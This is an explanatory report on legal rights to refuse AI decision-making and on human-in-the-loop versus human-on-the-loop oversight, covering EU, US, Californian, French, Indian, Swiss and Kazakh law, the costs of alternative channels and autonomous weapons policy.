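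The right may not apply to an ordinary loan applicant. The directive is partly meant to cover services that lack detailed rules, and where another EU law already regulates explanations for a particular service, that law takes precedence. Consumer loans and mortgages both have such laws.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives loan applicants a different right, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can obtain human intervention, which means they can get an explanation of the assessment, give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The word "involves" makes this right wider than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, because an applicant can use it even if a loan officer made the final decision with the help of a score.

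The applicant has a right to have a person review what the software did, but still can't refuse the software and demand an assessment without it.

Neither directive applies to the patient, who isn't buying a financial service. The GDPR would help if the hospital let the model clear scans with no radiologist involved. Its stricter limits on sensitive data would then apply, and if the hospital relied on explicit consent, the patient could refuse. If a radiologist actually reads the images, that protection no longer applies, and EU law gives the patient no general right to have the scan read without AI.

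### Reaching a person in the United States

The American idea of a right to refuse is older than these rules. In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper with five principles for automated systems. The last, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", is that people should be able to opt out "in favor of a human alternative, where appropriate", and to reach a person who can quickly consider and fix a problem.

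The principle covered both refusing a system beforehand and seeking a remedy afterwards, and it applied to chatbots as well as systems that make decisions. What was "appropriate" depended on people's reasonable expectations in the context, on accessibility and on protection from especially harmful effects. The patient could have argued that people expect a doctor to read their scan, and the hospital could have replied that a doctor does read it. Neither could have relied on the Blueprint in court, because it was not binding.

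A narrower federal plan also failed. Elliott (2026) recalls in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* that in August 2024 the White House announced that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would start work on a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button. The bureau never proposed such a rule.

Elliott uses the case of Amy Pollick to show why the right to refuse AI matters. Hackers had emptied her PayPal account of $125. PayPal's automated assistant told her it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a human. She accepted, and it made the same offer again. This happened four times. Elliott points out that if an algorithm had denied her knee surgery, a growing number of states would have required a licensed person to approve the denial.

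Since 2025, California has barred health plans from denying care on the basis of an algorithm alone. Georgia and Utah passed similar laws in 2026. Under Georgia's law, which takes effect in 2027, insurers may use AI to speed up requests for treatment approval, but a human must review and approve every refusal.

Elliott presents these laws as partial versions of the right Pollick needed, but they require a human to take part in a decision whether or not the patient asks, and they don't guarantee that the patient can talk to that person. Pollick's problem was that nobody had looked at her case, rather than that someone had made a bad decision, so a right to have a decision reviewed would have helped her little.

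Some laws give people a right to reach a human, but they tend to be narrow. Since January 2026, California has required food delivery platforms to connect customers to a person when an automated system can't resolve their problem. This gives a customer with a missing meal a firmer claim to human help than Pollick had over a stolen $125. The right is still limited, because customers must try the automated system first and can't refuse it from the start.

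Elliott would go much further and let anyone deal with a person instead of an AI if they want to. This is attractive for customer service, because chatbots often fail customers with unusual problems. It would be expensive if everyone used it, but a company could reduce the demand by improving its chatbot. However, the proposal doesn't address back-office models. A helpful employee at PayPal might still have had no power to override the software that handled Pollick's claim.

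The state insurance laws would protect the patient if an insurer used software to deny payment for the scan, but they don't govern how the hospital reads it. Texas law comes closer to a right to refuse. Since September 2025, it has required health care practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. A patient in Texas can then look for another hospital or ask for a reading without AI, but the law doesn't oblige the radiologist to provide one.

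### California's opt-out and the appeal that replaces it

California's privacy regulations contain the most developed right to refuse AI that businesses use internally. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must generally let consumers opt out. Significant decisions are those about lending, housing, education, employment or health care.

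The business must notify consumers before it uses the technology on them, and the notice must explain how it would make the decision if they opted out. If a consumer opts out before the processing begins, the business may not start it. If the consumer opts out later, the business must stop within fifteen business days and may not keep or use the personal information that the technology has already processed. Consumers can therefore use this right before or during a decision, whereas Colorado and the EU offer reviews afterwards.

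A lender can avoid these requirements by involving a competent human in every decision, because its software then falls outside the regulations' definition of the technology. The regulations also make exceptions for some software that meets this definition. An employer or college may deny the opt-out if it uses a tool only to assess how well applicants would perform, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers tools for assigning work and setting pay.

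Under the most important exception, the human appeal exception, a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and must consider the information the person submits. The business must also explain how to appeal and make appealing easy.

A business has good reason to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. For example, a lender might have 10,000 applicants, of whom its software refuses 2,000. If 5% of all applicants opt out, loan officers must decide 500 applications without the software. If the lender offers an appeal instead and 5% of the refused applicants use it, loan officers must review only 100. Refused applicants have a stronger motive to act than people awaiting a decision, but more than a quarter of them would have to appeal for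 the reviews to outnumber the opt-outs.

Elliott calls human review under these rules "a loophole for companies, not a right for customers", which is a little harsh. Many applicants have no objection to software as long as it approves them, and an appeal gives them a person when they want one. For an applicant with an unusual history, a reviewer who must consider new information may be worth more than an opt-out they would probably have ignored. But the exception removes the whole value of the right for someone who doesn't want software to judge them in the first place, and the business decides whether to offer the opt-out or the appeal.

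The patient's case would probably fail in California, even though the regulations list health care among the significant decisions. A radiologist who reads the images properly and can disagree with the model counts as human involvement, so the right to opt out doesn't apply. The state's privacy law also largely exempts medical information that health privacy laws already protect, and it generally doesn't apply to non-profit organisations, which run many hospitals.

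Even if the law covered the hospital and the model read scans without a human, the hospital could offer an appeal instead of the opt-out. An appeal would help a patient whom the model wrongly flagged, because they would have a reason to ask for a second look. But a patient whose tumour the model missed would receive a letter saying the scan was clear, so they would have no reason to appeal.

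## Refusing AI without losing the service

Kazakhstan's law seems to let a bank close the application of anyone who refuses its scoring software. Hardly anyone who needs a loan will refuse on those terms. The right to refuse AI therefore needs a no-detriment condition, a rule that people who refuse AI must not get worse service than people who accept it.

### What counts as a detriment

An organisation can offer an alternative to AI and still discourage people from choosing it, most simply by charging more for it. A bank might charge €30 to have a loan officer assess an application, or give €30 off to everyone who accepts assessment by software. Either way, a customer who refuses the software pays €30 more than one who accepts it, so a ban on surcharges that allowed discounts would achieve little.

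Waiting time can matter more than money. A claimant who could get benefits tomorrow with AI or in three months without it has little choice. The quality of the human service is harder to check from outside, since the person at the counter may only be able to read out what the software decided.

Reach concerns who can get to the alternative, and how easily. An office in the capital that opens only on Tuesday mornings is of little use to a claimant 200 kilometres away. Refusing can also be difficult. Naumov (2024), in *The right to refuse digital technologies in the field of artificial intelligence*, criticises a 2022 Russian law on the state's biometric database. People may refuse to have their data in it, but only in writing and in person at a public service centre.

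People who refuse AI cannot get exactly the same service as those who accept it, because an employee needs longer than software to work through a file, and a radiologist without AI may miss a tumour that the model would have marked. A workable condition has to separate the disadvantages of doing without AI from those the organisation adds. A claimant who refuses AI accepts that a manual assessment takes an hour instead of fifteen minutes. But if the file lies untouched for three months because the organisation did not hire enough staff, it has added a disadvantage that a law can forbid.

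### Services people can't do without

No legislature would require every business to keep serving people who refuse AI. Someone who dislikes a music app's AI recommendations can use another app or buy records. The case for the requirement depends on how badly people need a service and whether they can get it elsewhere.

Benefits meet both tests, because a claimant may need the money for food and can usually get it from only one office. Identity documents also meet both, because people need them to get many other services. Health care qualifies because going without it can do permanent harm, even where a patient could choose another hospital. Transport takes people to work and the doctor, often on a route that only one company serves.

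It is hard to receive wages or pay rent without a current account, but many people manage without a consumer loan. Our loan applicant therefore has a weaker claim to an alternative channel than a benefits claimant does. Competition might let the applicant switch to a bank where loan officers still decide without a score, but not if every bank uses similar software.

### Consent that costs the person the service

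The nearest existing rule is the GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given. Under recital 42, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". Under Article 7(4), a court judging whether consent was free must take the utmost account of whether a company made its service conditional on consent to data processing that isn't necessary for the contract.

Courts apply this strictly. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2018), presumes that such consent is not voluntary unless special circumstances show otherwise. The Munich appeal court, OLG München, held in *Urteil v. 23.04.2026* (2026) that an online shop may not make registration depend on agreeing to a newsletter if customers have no genuine choice.

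A German case about train tickets concerns something closer to a basic service. From October 2023 Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, sold its saver fares only to customers who gave an email address or a mobile number, even at a ticket counter. According to the law firm ADVANT Beiten's *Privacy Ticker July 2025* (2025), the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled that the railway had no legal basis for collecting these data. Customers had not consented freely, particularly given the company's dominant position. The data were also unnecessary for the contract, because staff could hand over the ticket.

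Passengers who didn't give their contact details could still travel, but only at the standard fare. The ruling therefore treats losing a discount as a serious matter, not only losing the whole service. By then Deutsche Bahn had also met resistance from customers, and heise online's *Backtracking on digital plans* reported that the company had decided to drop the email requirement. The consumer federation vzbv had brought the case. Its *Wahlfreiheit statt Digitalzwang im Öffentlichen Verkehr* ("Freedom of choice instead of compulsory digitalisation in public transport") cites a survey in which 47% of respondents said they would feel somewhat or severely restricted if they could buy tickets only digitally.

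The railways have two objections to the court's reasoning, which data protection experts discussed at a meeting of CIT, an international body for railway law. First, the railways think the court treated the contract as only about carrying the passenger, although EU law also obliges them to keep passengers informed about their journey. Second, they think a company should be free to attach conditions to a special offer. The first objection has some merit, since a text message about a cancelled train is useful, but a passenger who doesn't want the message can look at the departure board.

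According to CIT, the court found the data unnecessary because the railway sold standard tickets without them. Under this reasoning, an alternative is evidence against the company that offers it, and a company that removes the alternative can argue that it has no other way to provide the service. A court could still reject that argument, but a law on refusing AI would do better to expressly require companies to offer an alternative.

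A larger gap in the consent rule is that it applies only where an organisation relies on consent. A benefits office usually relies on its legal duties instead, and a bank may rely on its contract with the customer. Even where consent is invalid, the GDPR only makes the processing unlawful and doesn't oblige anyone to provide the service in another way.

### What courts have required of digital-only services

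Courts have rarely had to decide whether someone who refuses AI must still get a service. The closest rulings, including the one on train tickets, concern services available only digitally. They are analogies rather than precedents on AI, and most protect people who cannot use a system rather than those who prefer not to.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, set out the most general test after the government obliged foreigners in 2021 to apply online for certain residence permits. The court's *Peut-on imposer aux usagers d'accomplir des démarches administratives en ligne* (2022) explains that the government may make an online procedure compulsory only if people keep normal access to the public service and can effectively exercise their rights. The administration has to consider the type and complexity of the procedure, how the online tool works, and what difficulties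 its users have.

For residence permits, the court set two conditions. The administration must help people who have no internet access or struggle with the website. If someone still cannot apply because of the way the website is designed or works, the administration must offer another way to apply. The court was strict because applicants could lose the right to stay in France if the state failed to register their applications.

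Applied to AI, this test would help a claimant whose family situation doesn't fit any of the options a chatbot can handle, but not a claimant who can use the chatbot and objects to it. The criteria are still useful for deciding which services need an alternative channel, since they cover both the stakes and the people affected.

The ruling proved hard to enforce. *Dématérialisation des demandes de titre de séjour* (2023), by the campaign group LDH, complained that the government had taken ten months to change the rules, and that the new decree had no effect because the order setting out the details was missing. *Dématérialisation des demandes de titre de séjour* (2023), by the lawyers' union SAF, found in June that most prefectures, the state's local offices, still did not provide the required access to a counter.

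An alternative may exist but be slow. The Tribunal administratif de Montreuil (2022) considered a prefecture near Paris that let foreigners request an appointment by post. The prefect said that postal requests had no priority, but the court still regarded them as an alternative to the online service. It noted that the applicants had not shown that they were unable to get an appointment by post. Under a no-detriment condition, the court would also have had to compare the waiting times.

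### When the machine doesn't recognise a person

India's experience shows what can happen when people have no reliable alternative. Its identity system, Aadhaar, links a number to a person's photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. The government may require people to identify themselves through Aadhaar to receive food rations and other welfare benefits.

In the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the majority upheld this requirement but acknowledged that it made enrolment virtually compulsory for people who need benefits. Opponents argued that the system would exclude people it failed to recognise. The majority replied that the responsible authority claimed an accuracy of 99.76%, and that the programme could not be "crucified on the unproven plea of exclusion of some".

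Even if that figure is accurate, a system that fails for 0.24% of users would leave 720,000 people unrecognised if 300 million relied on it. The majority compared keeping Aadhaar with scrapping it, and scrapping it would have hurt everyone it served well. But a ration shop could also keep the scanner and accept another document when it fails. The Supreme Court of India ordered something like this for children, who must receive benefits on the basis of other documents if they can't produce an Aadhaar number. It also noted that the Act provides for other means of identification for people who have not yet received a number. An adult who had a number but worn fingerprints had less to rely on, mainly the government's assurance that it would try not to deprive anyone eligible of benefits.

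Human Rights Watch's *India Top Court OKs Biometric ID Program* (2018) cites activists in Rajasthan who reported that at least 2.5 million families could not get rations in the ten months after authentication became mandatory there. Old people and manual labourers are especially likely to have fingerprints that a scanner cannot read. In October 2017 the government told states not to deny grain just because a family lacked an Aadhaar number or had not linked it to a ration card, but reports of denials continued. Human Rights Watch adds that India's Supreme Court told the authorities to investigate failed authentications and find other ways to identify people.

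The Court went further in April 2025, in *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*. *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (Simte, 2025) recounts that the petitioners could not pass digital identity checks. Some checks required them to blink at a camera or align their faces with a template, which people with facial injuries or impaired sight could not do. The Court held that the design of the checks violated their constitutional rights and issued 20 directions, including to accept thumbprints and allow paper-based and offline options. Because modern face recognition is a form of AI, this is the closest of the rulings to a right to an alternative channel, although it too is about people whom the system excludes.

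### Three Swiss votes on life offline

In June 2023, voters in Geneva added a right to "digital integrity" to the canton's constitution. The text, in the Grand Conseil de Genève's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022), includes a right to "une vie hors ligne" (a life offline). People don't have to give a reason for wanting one, such as being unable to use digital services. Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right* describes this as a guarantee that state services will never become entirely digital.

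Over 90% of voters in Geneva approved a right to digital integrity. Neuchâtel followed in November 2024 with 91.51% in favour, although The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024) reports a turnout of only 28.74%. Neither text expressly mentions AI, and an employee at a counter might still type a claimant's answers into an AI model. How far the right extends will depend on the courts.

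The Pirate Party's initiative in Zurich did cover that case, with a right "not to be judged by a machine" as well as a right to an offline life. The cantonal authorities warned that they would have to build costly parallel structures. According to Swissinfo's *Voters prevent Zurich from imposing 30km/h limit on main roads*, 74.61% of voters rejected the initiative, and 55.63% rejected a milder counter-proposal.

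The cost of a second channel may explain part of the difference between the cantons, but probably not all of it. A majority still voted against the counter-proposal, even though Swissinfo's summary of it mentions information security and a right not to be constantly monitored, but no right to an offline life. Party support in Geneva and Neuchâtel had also been almost unanimous.

### Naumov's case for a general right

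Victor Naumov, a professor of information law in Moscow, argues for a universal right to refuse digital technology, including AI. In his view, governments and companies introduce new systems faster than anyone can assess the risks, and users cannot find out how the systems work or negotiate over their use. He compares them to people who sign a standard contract they had no part in writing. The law already protects such people as the weaker party, and he wants the same protection for users of digital technology.

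Naumov's "universal" right would apply only in areas where an interdisciplinary expert review finds a possible threat to people or society, and he doesn't expect every organisation to keep a non-digital channel. In these areas, people would be presumed not to consent until they agreed explicitly, knowingly and voluntarily, and they could withdraw their consent at any time. Businesses and the state would have to provide an alternative and could not favour digital dealings over traditional ones. He would begin with education, to protect children.

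The comparison with standard contracts is persuasive because it doesn't depend on AI being harmful, but it doesn't fully support Naumov's position. Contract law usually protects a weaker party by striking out unfair terms, and rarely makes the stronger party offer a different product. To justify that requirement, he also needs to show that people can't reasonably go without the service. An expert review could establish this, but his criterion for the review is a threat to people's interests, which is not quite the same. It could exclude a harmless chatbot that is the only way to reach a benefits office and include a risky one that sells concert tickets.

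His ban on advantages is also very broad. A train company that saves €2 by selling a ticket online could not pass the saving on to the customer. The ban is defensible for an essential service, where a discount can pressure poor people into accepting the technology, but it seems excessive elsewhere.

Naumov reports that 54% of experts in a Russian survey wanted a legal right to refuse digital technology. Because the respondents were experts, the survey is weak evidence of how many ordinary people would use the right. He also describes a Russian rule that already lets debtors refuse AI. When a debt collector's robot phones a debtor, it must identify itself as a robot and the debtor must be able to continue with a human. Naumov believes violations are still widespread and calls for tougher penalties.

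### The cost of a second channel

The cost of an alternative channel depends on how many people use it and how much longer the work takes without AI. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week, and an employee spends 15 minutes on each claim with AI and an hour without it.

If everybody accepts AI, the office needs 250 hours of work a week. If 5% refuse, it needs 237.5 hours for the 950 claims handled with AI and 50 hours for the 50 handled manually, a total of 287.5 hours, or 15% more. In general, if a share *r* of claimants refuse and manual handling takes *k* times as long, the workload grows by *r*(*k* − 1), which here is 0.05 × 3.

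The extra 37.5 hours a week are roughly one full-time job. At €40 an hour, they cost €1,500, which is €30 for each person who refuses, or €1.50 each if the office spreads the cost over all claims.

Now suppose the office hires nobody and its staff's 250 hours were already full. Unfinished work then grows by 37.5 hours a week and reaches 375 hours after ten weeks. Which claimants wait depends on which claims the staff handle first.

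| Order of work | Wait for a new claim with AI | Wait for a new claim without AI |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 1.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| Claims with AI first | None | 30 weeks |
| Claims without AI first | 1.9 weeks | None |

The wait is 30 weeks because claims with AI leave only 12.5 hours a week for claims without it. An office could easily end up with this arrangement, since handling the quick claims first keeps its average waiting time low. It could still point to the alternative channel in court, but few claimants could wait long enough to use it. A law could prevent this by requiring one queue or by setting the same deadline for both kinds of claim. Without extra staff, refusals in a single queue make everyone wait longer, including the people who accept AI.

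The extra hours look smaller compared with the hours AI saves. Without AI, the office would need 1,000 hours a week. AI saves 750 of them if everyone accepts it and 712.5 if 5% refuse, so the office loses 5% of its savings. On these assumptions, the share of savings it loses always equals the share of people who refuse.

The example leaves out fixed costs, which are the more serious problem. An office with 100 claims a week would have only five manual ones, but would still need somebody who knows how to decide them and can cover for absences. Several offices could share a caseworker, but some claimants would have to travel further. Business advisers in Russia worried about the cost of rebuilding a department. Keeping a few experienced people is cheaper, which is a reason to pass such a law early.

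Somebody has to pay the €30. Charging it to those who refuse would be fair in the sense that they cause the expense, and may be acceptable for a service people can easily do without. For benefits it would defeat the purpose, because the poorest claimants could least afford to refuse. Spreading the cost over taxpayers or all customers would make people who are happy with AI subsidise those who aren't. Public services already spread costs this way, for instance when a post office serves a remote village at the usual price.

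### Fraud checks and AI that nobody can remove

Some checks lose their value if people can decline them. A person with three false identities, for example, would refuse the software that looks for duplicates. India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar partly for this reason, after describing widespread corruption and bogus ration cards. It found no measure that was less restrictive and would achieve the same purpose, and the petitioners had not suggested one.

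This justifies requiring an identity check, though not necessarily one done by a machine. A claimant can prove who they are by showing documents to an official, as India's Supreme Court later accepted for people who cannot pass a face scan. The alternative has to be about as hard to cheat, or fraudsters will choose it. A bank can reasonably refuse an opt-out where only software can do the job, such as comparing millions of payments for suspicious patterns. It can still have an employee review a flagged payment before it freezes the customer's account.

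Some services cannot be provided without AI, as with the hospital scanner that needs it to build an image. Even a customer's emailed refusal of AI goes through the bank's spam filter before anyone reads it. A right to refuse all AI would therefore be impossible to honour. A legislature could limit the right to systems that talk to people, assess them or decide about them. That would exclude the spam filter and probably the scanner's image processing, but cover the model that marks tumours.

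That limit will not always help, because an organisation may build its whole assessment method around a model. An insurer that has priced policies with AI for ten years may have no other formula and no employees who could develop one. Naumov wants experts to review a technology before its mass introduction. This timing matters for alternative channels because the old method and the people who know it are still there. Once they are gone, a customer who refuses the model must go without the policy, unless the law requires the insurer to develop another way to set a price.

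## Human in the loop and human on the loop

Most people will never refuse an AI system, either because they don't mind it or because the law gives them no way to. They depend on the people who supervise the system to catch its errors. Organisations arrange this supervision in two main ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the human does nothing.

When a human is in the loop, no decision takes effect until a human approves it. With a human on the loop, the software acts by default, while a human watches and can intervene. Suppose the loan officer at our bank falls ill at noon and nobody takes over. If the officer was in the loop, the bank grants and refuses no loans that afternoon. If the officer was on the loop, the software keeps granting and refusing them.

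### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux define the two designs by the person's causal role in the decision. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning the process produces a decision without the person's contribution, but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

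The difference may be hard to see on a screen. On an influential scale of automation from 2000, the computer acts at one level if a human approves, and at the next unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that the scale presents this as one more small step, although the human's role changes completely. At the bank, an officer could see the same file and score with either an "approve" button or a "stop" button and a ten-minute countdown. If the officer does nothing for ten minutes, the refusal is held up with the "approve" button but goes through with the "stop" button.

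When a supervisor watches a decision and chooses not to intervene, the decision goes ahead as it would have without supervision. Baum and Laux still think such watching has value, because the supervisor would have stopped a faulty decision. But good supervision is hard to prove, because the results are the same whether a supervisor carefully checked a hundred sound decisions or ignored them.

The same person can be in the loop for one task and on the loop for another. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver objects. Similarly, a bank might let software grant loans by itself but require an officer to approve every refusal. Georgia's new law on health insurers makes the same distinction, requiring human approval for denials only. Calling the bank's whole system "human in the loop" would be misleading,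 because no one has to approve the loans it grants. A law that uses the term needs to specify which decision it applies to.

Neither being in the loop nor being on the loop guarantees that the human thinks independently. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge who weighs a risk score against the rest of the case could have done so. A hospital doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for years may have learned to see danger the way the system does, and may keep doing so even when overriding it. Even though this doctor is experienced and attentive, they could easily miss what the system misses.

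For this reason, Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone prepared and able to monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. A clerk who signs every refusal without reading it is in the loop but is not an overseer in this sense. Baum and Laux consider oversight a demanding form of being on the loop, and they interpret the EU AI Act's oversight duty the same way.

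### The human who sets the limits

Some people who control an AI system never deal with individual decisions. A bank manager might set the maximum loan, exclude postcodes from the model's inputs, and read a monthly report on refused applicants. Each loan decision takes effect without the manager's approval, and the manager cannot stop any single one.

Baum and Laux also count this manager as a human on the loop, but they distinguish the manager's tasks by when they happen. Setting limits before the system runs is "anticipatory" control, while reading the report and adjusting the model afterwards is "asynchronous" control. Under "synchronous" control, by contrast, a person can still stop a decision before it takes effect, however much time passes. If the bank held all of Monday's decisions until someone had reviewed them on Friday, the control would still be synchronous.

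Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory control from design, which also limits what a system can do later. They say anticipatory control concerns a live system in a particular setting, and the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. A manager who chose a threshold once and could never change it would only have made a design choice.

It seems better to treat the manager as a third position. For an applicant, it matters more whether anyone can stop a wrong refusal than whether that person works by approval or by veto. The manager can't help someone the software has already refused, except through an appeal. But the manager can see that the software refuses twice as many people from one district as from another, which an officer reviewing files one at a time would probably never notice.

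### Autonomous weapons

The loop terms have an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons can do both on their own, supervised by an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both without any human input or interaction (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

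Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive doesn't use the loop terms, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the directive's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human in the loop, engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target a person chose. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator.

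Human Rights Watch noted that the American definition of an autonomous weapon also covers weapons with a human on the loop. This is consistent with the test of what happens if the human does nothing, because a supervised weapon fires without an order. Having a supervisor may make the weapon less dangerous, but it is still just as autonomous.

The United States does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, according to Horowitz (2025), whose *Autonomous Weapon Systems* calls the common belief that it does a myth. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required only that the design of such weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the January 2023 version kept that standard. According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgment doesn't require manual control and can consist of broader decisions about how,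 when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who makes only those decisions sets the conditions for the weapon's use without approving each target.

This policy may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but not for a human in the loop. The same month, a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

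Weapons also show why a product's label is a poor guide to the human's role. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still had to make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone may be the reverse case. Its manufacturer says a human operator carries out its strikes, but some analysts believe it chose targets by itself in Libya, which the manufacturer disputes. The same machine can belong in either category, depending on its settings and its users' orders.

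Human approval can also become outdated. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the targets a human selected. The person who approved the attack was judging a formation in one place, and may have known nothing about who else was on the roads where the tanks are now.

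### Three classes in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has turned the distinction into a general classification of AI systems. Article 17 of the AI law of the Republic of Kazakhstan sorts them by how independently they make decisions:

- Systems of low autonomy produce recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice.
- Systems of medium autonomy make decisions, but a person can correct or cancel them.
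- Systems of high autonomy make decisions that no person can correct or cancel, either because the design excludes it or because it is technically impossible.

These classes correspond roughly to a human in, on and out of the loop. The bank manager who sets limits does not fit neatly into any of them, because the law classifies systems only by whether someone can correct a decision, not by whether someone constrained it beforehand. The law separately defines three levels of risk, based on how much harm a system's disruption or failure could do. A system that only advises the operators of a power grid could therefore have low autonomy and high risk.

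The law doesn't specify who the "person" making the final choice is, so a business such as an online shop might argue that its recommendations have low autonomy because the shopper decides what to buy. A legal commentary published by Chambers calls this a fundamental error. The commentary takes "person" to mean someone who works for the system's owner and checks its output. The shop's software selects and displays products within milliseconds, too fast for an employee to approve each display, so the software is deciding by itself.

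This seems the better reading. The software decides which twenty of fifty thousand products a shopper sees, and those twenty appear even if the shopper does nothing. The shopper's later choice is a different decision. And if a choice by any affected person were enough to make software count as low in autonomy, a bank could claim low autonomy for software that sets interest rates, because customers can turn down the loan.

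The law's wording partly supports the shop, since its description of low autonomy expressly mentions recommendations, and a court might take it literally. But the description is a much better fit for a doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis. The doctor can compare the suggestion with the patient's symptoms and reject it before it affects anyone, while a shopper can't check a product the software left out.

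If the shopper doesn't count, the shop's system probably has medium autonomy, provided that employees can remove a product or change the ranking. The shop could object that a correction comes too late for anyone who has already seen the page. The system might then have high autonomy, although that would be an odd classification for a list of recommended shoes. Article 17 bans manipulative techniques in AI systems of every class, so the classification doesn't exempt the shop from the ban.

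### Counting errors and hours

Requiring a person to approve every decision can let more errors through than having a person supervise the system. The following example uses invented figures to illustrate this.

Software makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 2% are wrong, so there are 200 errors. With humans in the loop, tired reviewers look at everything and catch 30% of the errors. With humans on the loop, an alert system flags 500 decisions, including 60% of the errors, and supervisors correct 70% of the errors they see. If *E* is the number of errors, the number that get through is:

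- in the loop: *E*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share that reviewers catch;
- on the loop: *E*(1 − *a* × *r* × *t*), where *a* is the share that alerts flag, *r* the share of those that supervisors correct, and *t* the share of corrections that come in time.

Reviewing a case takes 2 minutes in the loop, and investigating an alert takes 10.

| Design | Errors that get through | Staff time per day |
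|---|---|---|
| No human | 200 | None |
| In the loop | 140 | 333 hours |
| On the loop, all corrections in time | 116 | 83 hours |
| On the loop, half the corrections in time | 158 | 83 hours |

With eight-hour shifts, the bank would need 42 people in the loop or 11 on the loop. Having people on the loop is cheaper for the bank, but it lets fewer errors through only if at least 72% of the corrections come in time. A late correction can still help when a bank wrongly refuses a loan, since it can apologise and grant the loan the next day, but a hospital can't take back a dose of medicine it has already given.

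Humans also overturn correct decisions. The reviewers in the loop see 9,800 correct decisions a day. If they wrongly overturn only 1%, they add 98 errors, which brings the total to 238, more than if the bank did not employ the 42 reviewers. Of the supervisors' 500 alerts, 120 concern errors and 380 concern correct decisions. Even if the supervisors wrongly overturned 10% of those 380, they would add 38 errors, for a total of 154 if they always acted in time.

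The result depends heavily on the invented rates, and only experiments can show how many errors real overseers catch. If the reviewers caught half the errors instead of 30%, 100 would get through, fewer than under the best supervision in the table. The bank could try to reach that rate by giving reviewers 10 minutes per case, but it would then need 209 people instead of 42. Or it could keep the 42 and have them investigate 2,000 alerts a day, which might catch errors that were not among the first 500 alerts.

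The totals also don't show who is harmed by the errors. With humans on the loop, 80 of the 200 wrong decisions never trigger an alert, so no person looks at them. These may be the most unusual cases, especially if the alerts depend on the model's own confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong about people unlike those in its training data. With humans in the loop, someone spends two minutes on each of these 80 cases. A person who cares about individual justice could reasonably prefer that, even if it leads to more errors overall.

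### When there is no time to intervene

In some systems the supervisor can hardly ever act in time. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. The driver may be on the loop for the rest of the journey, but the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct.

The same is true if the software fails to brake. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so it reaches a pedestrian who steps into the road 20 metres ahead in less than a second and a half. An ordinary driver has to notice the pedestrian and brake. A driver who supervises software must also realise that the software isn't going to brake, and the natural way to find out is to wait a moment. If all this takes two seconds, the car has travelled 28 metres.

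A supervisor can prevent harm only if there is enough time between the first warning and the harm to notice the problem, understand it and act. Good training reduces the time a person needs, but routine increases it. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" argued that automation often makes the remaining human work harder while giving people less practice at it. For example, a driver may have nothing to do for three hours and then have to take over in a situation that the software can't handle.

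Putting the driver in the loop would be worse still, because a car that waited for permission to brake would hit the pedestrian if the driver hesitated. A human in the loop is safe only where the system can safely do nothing while it waits for a decision. A bank can usually leave a loan application until the next day, although the delay may harm an applicant with a deadline. But if a benefits office stops all payments when its reviewer is ill, people may go without food.

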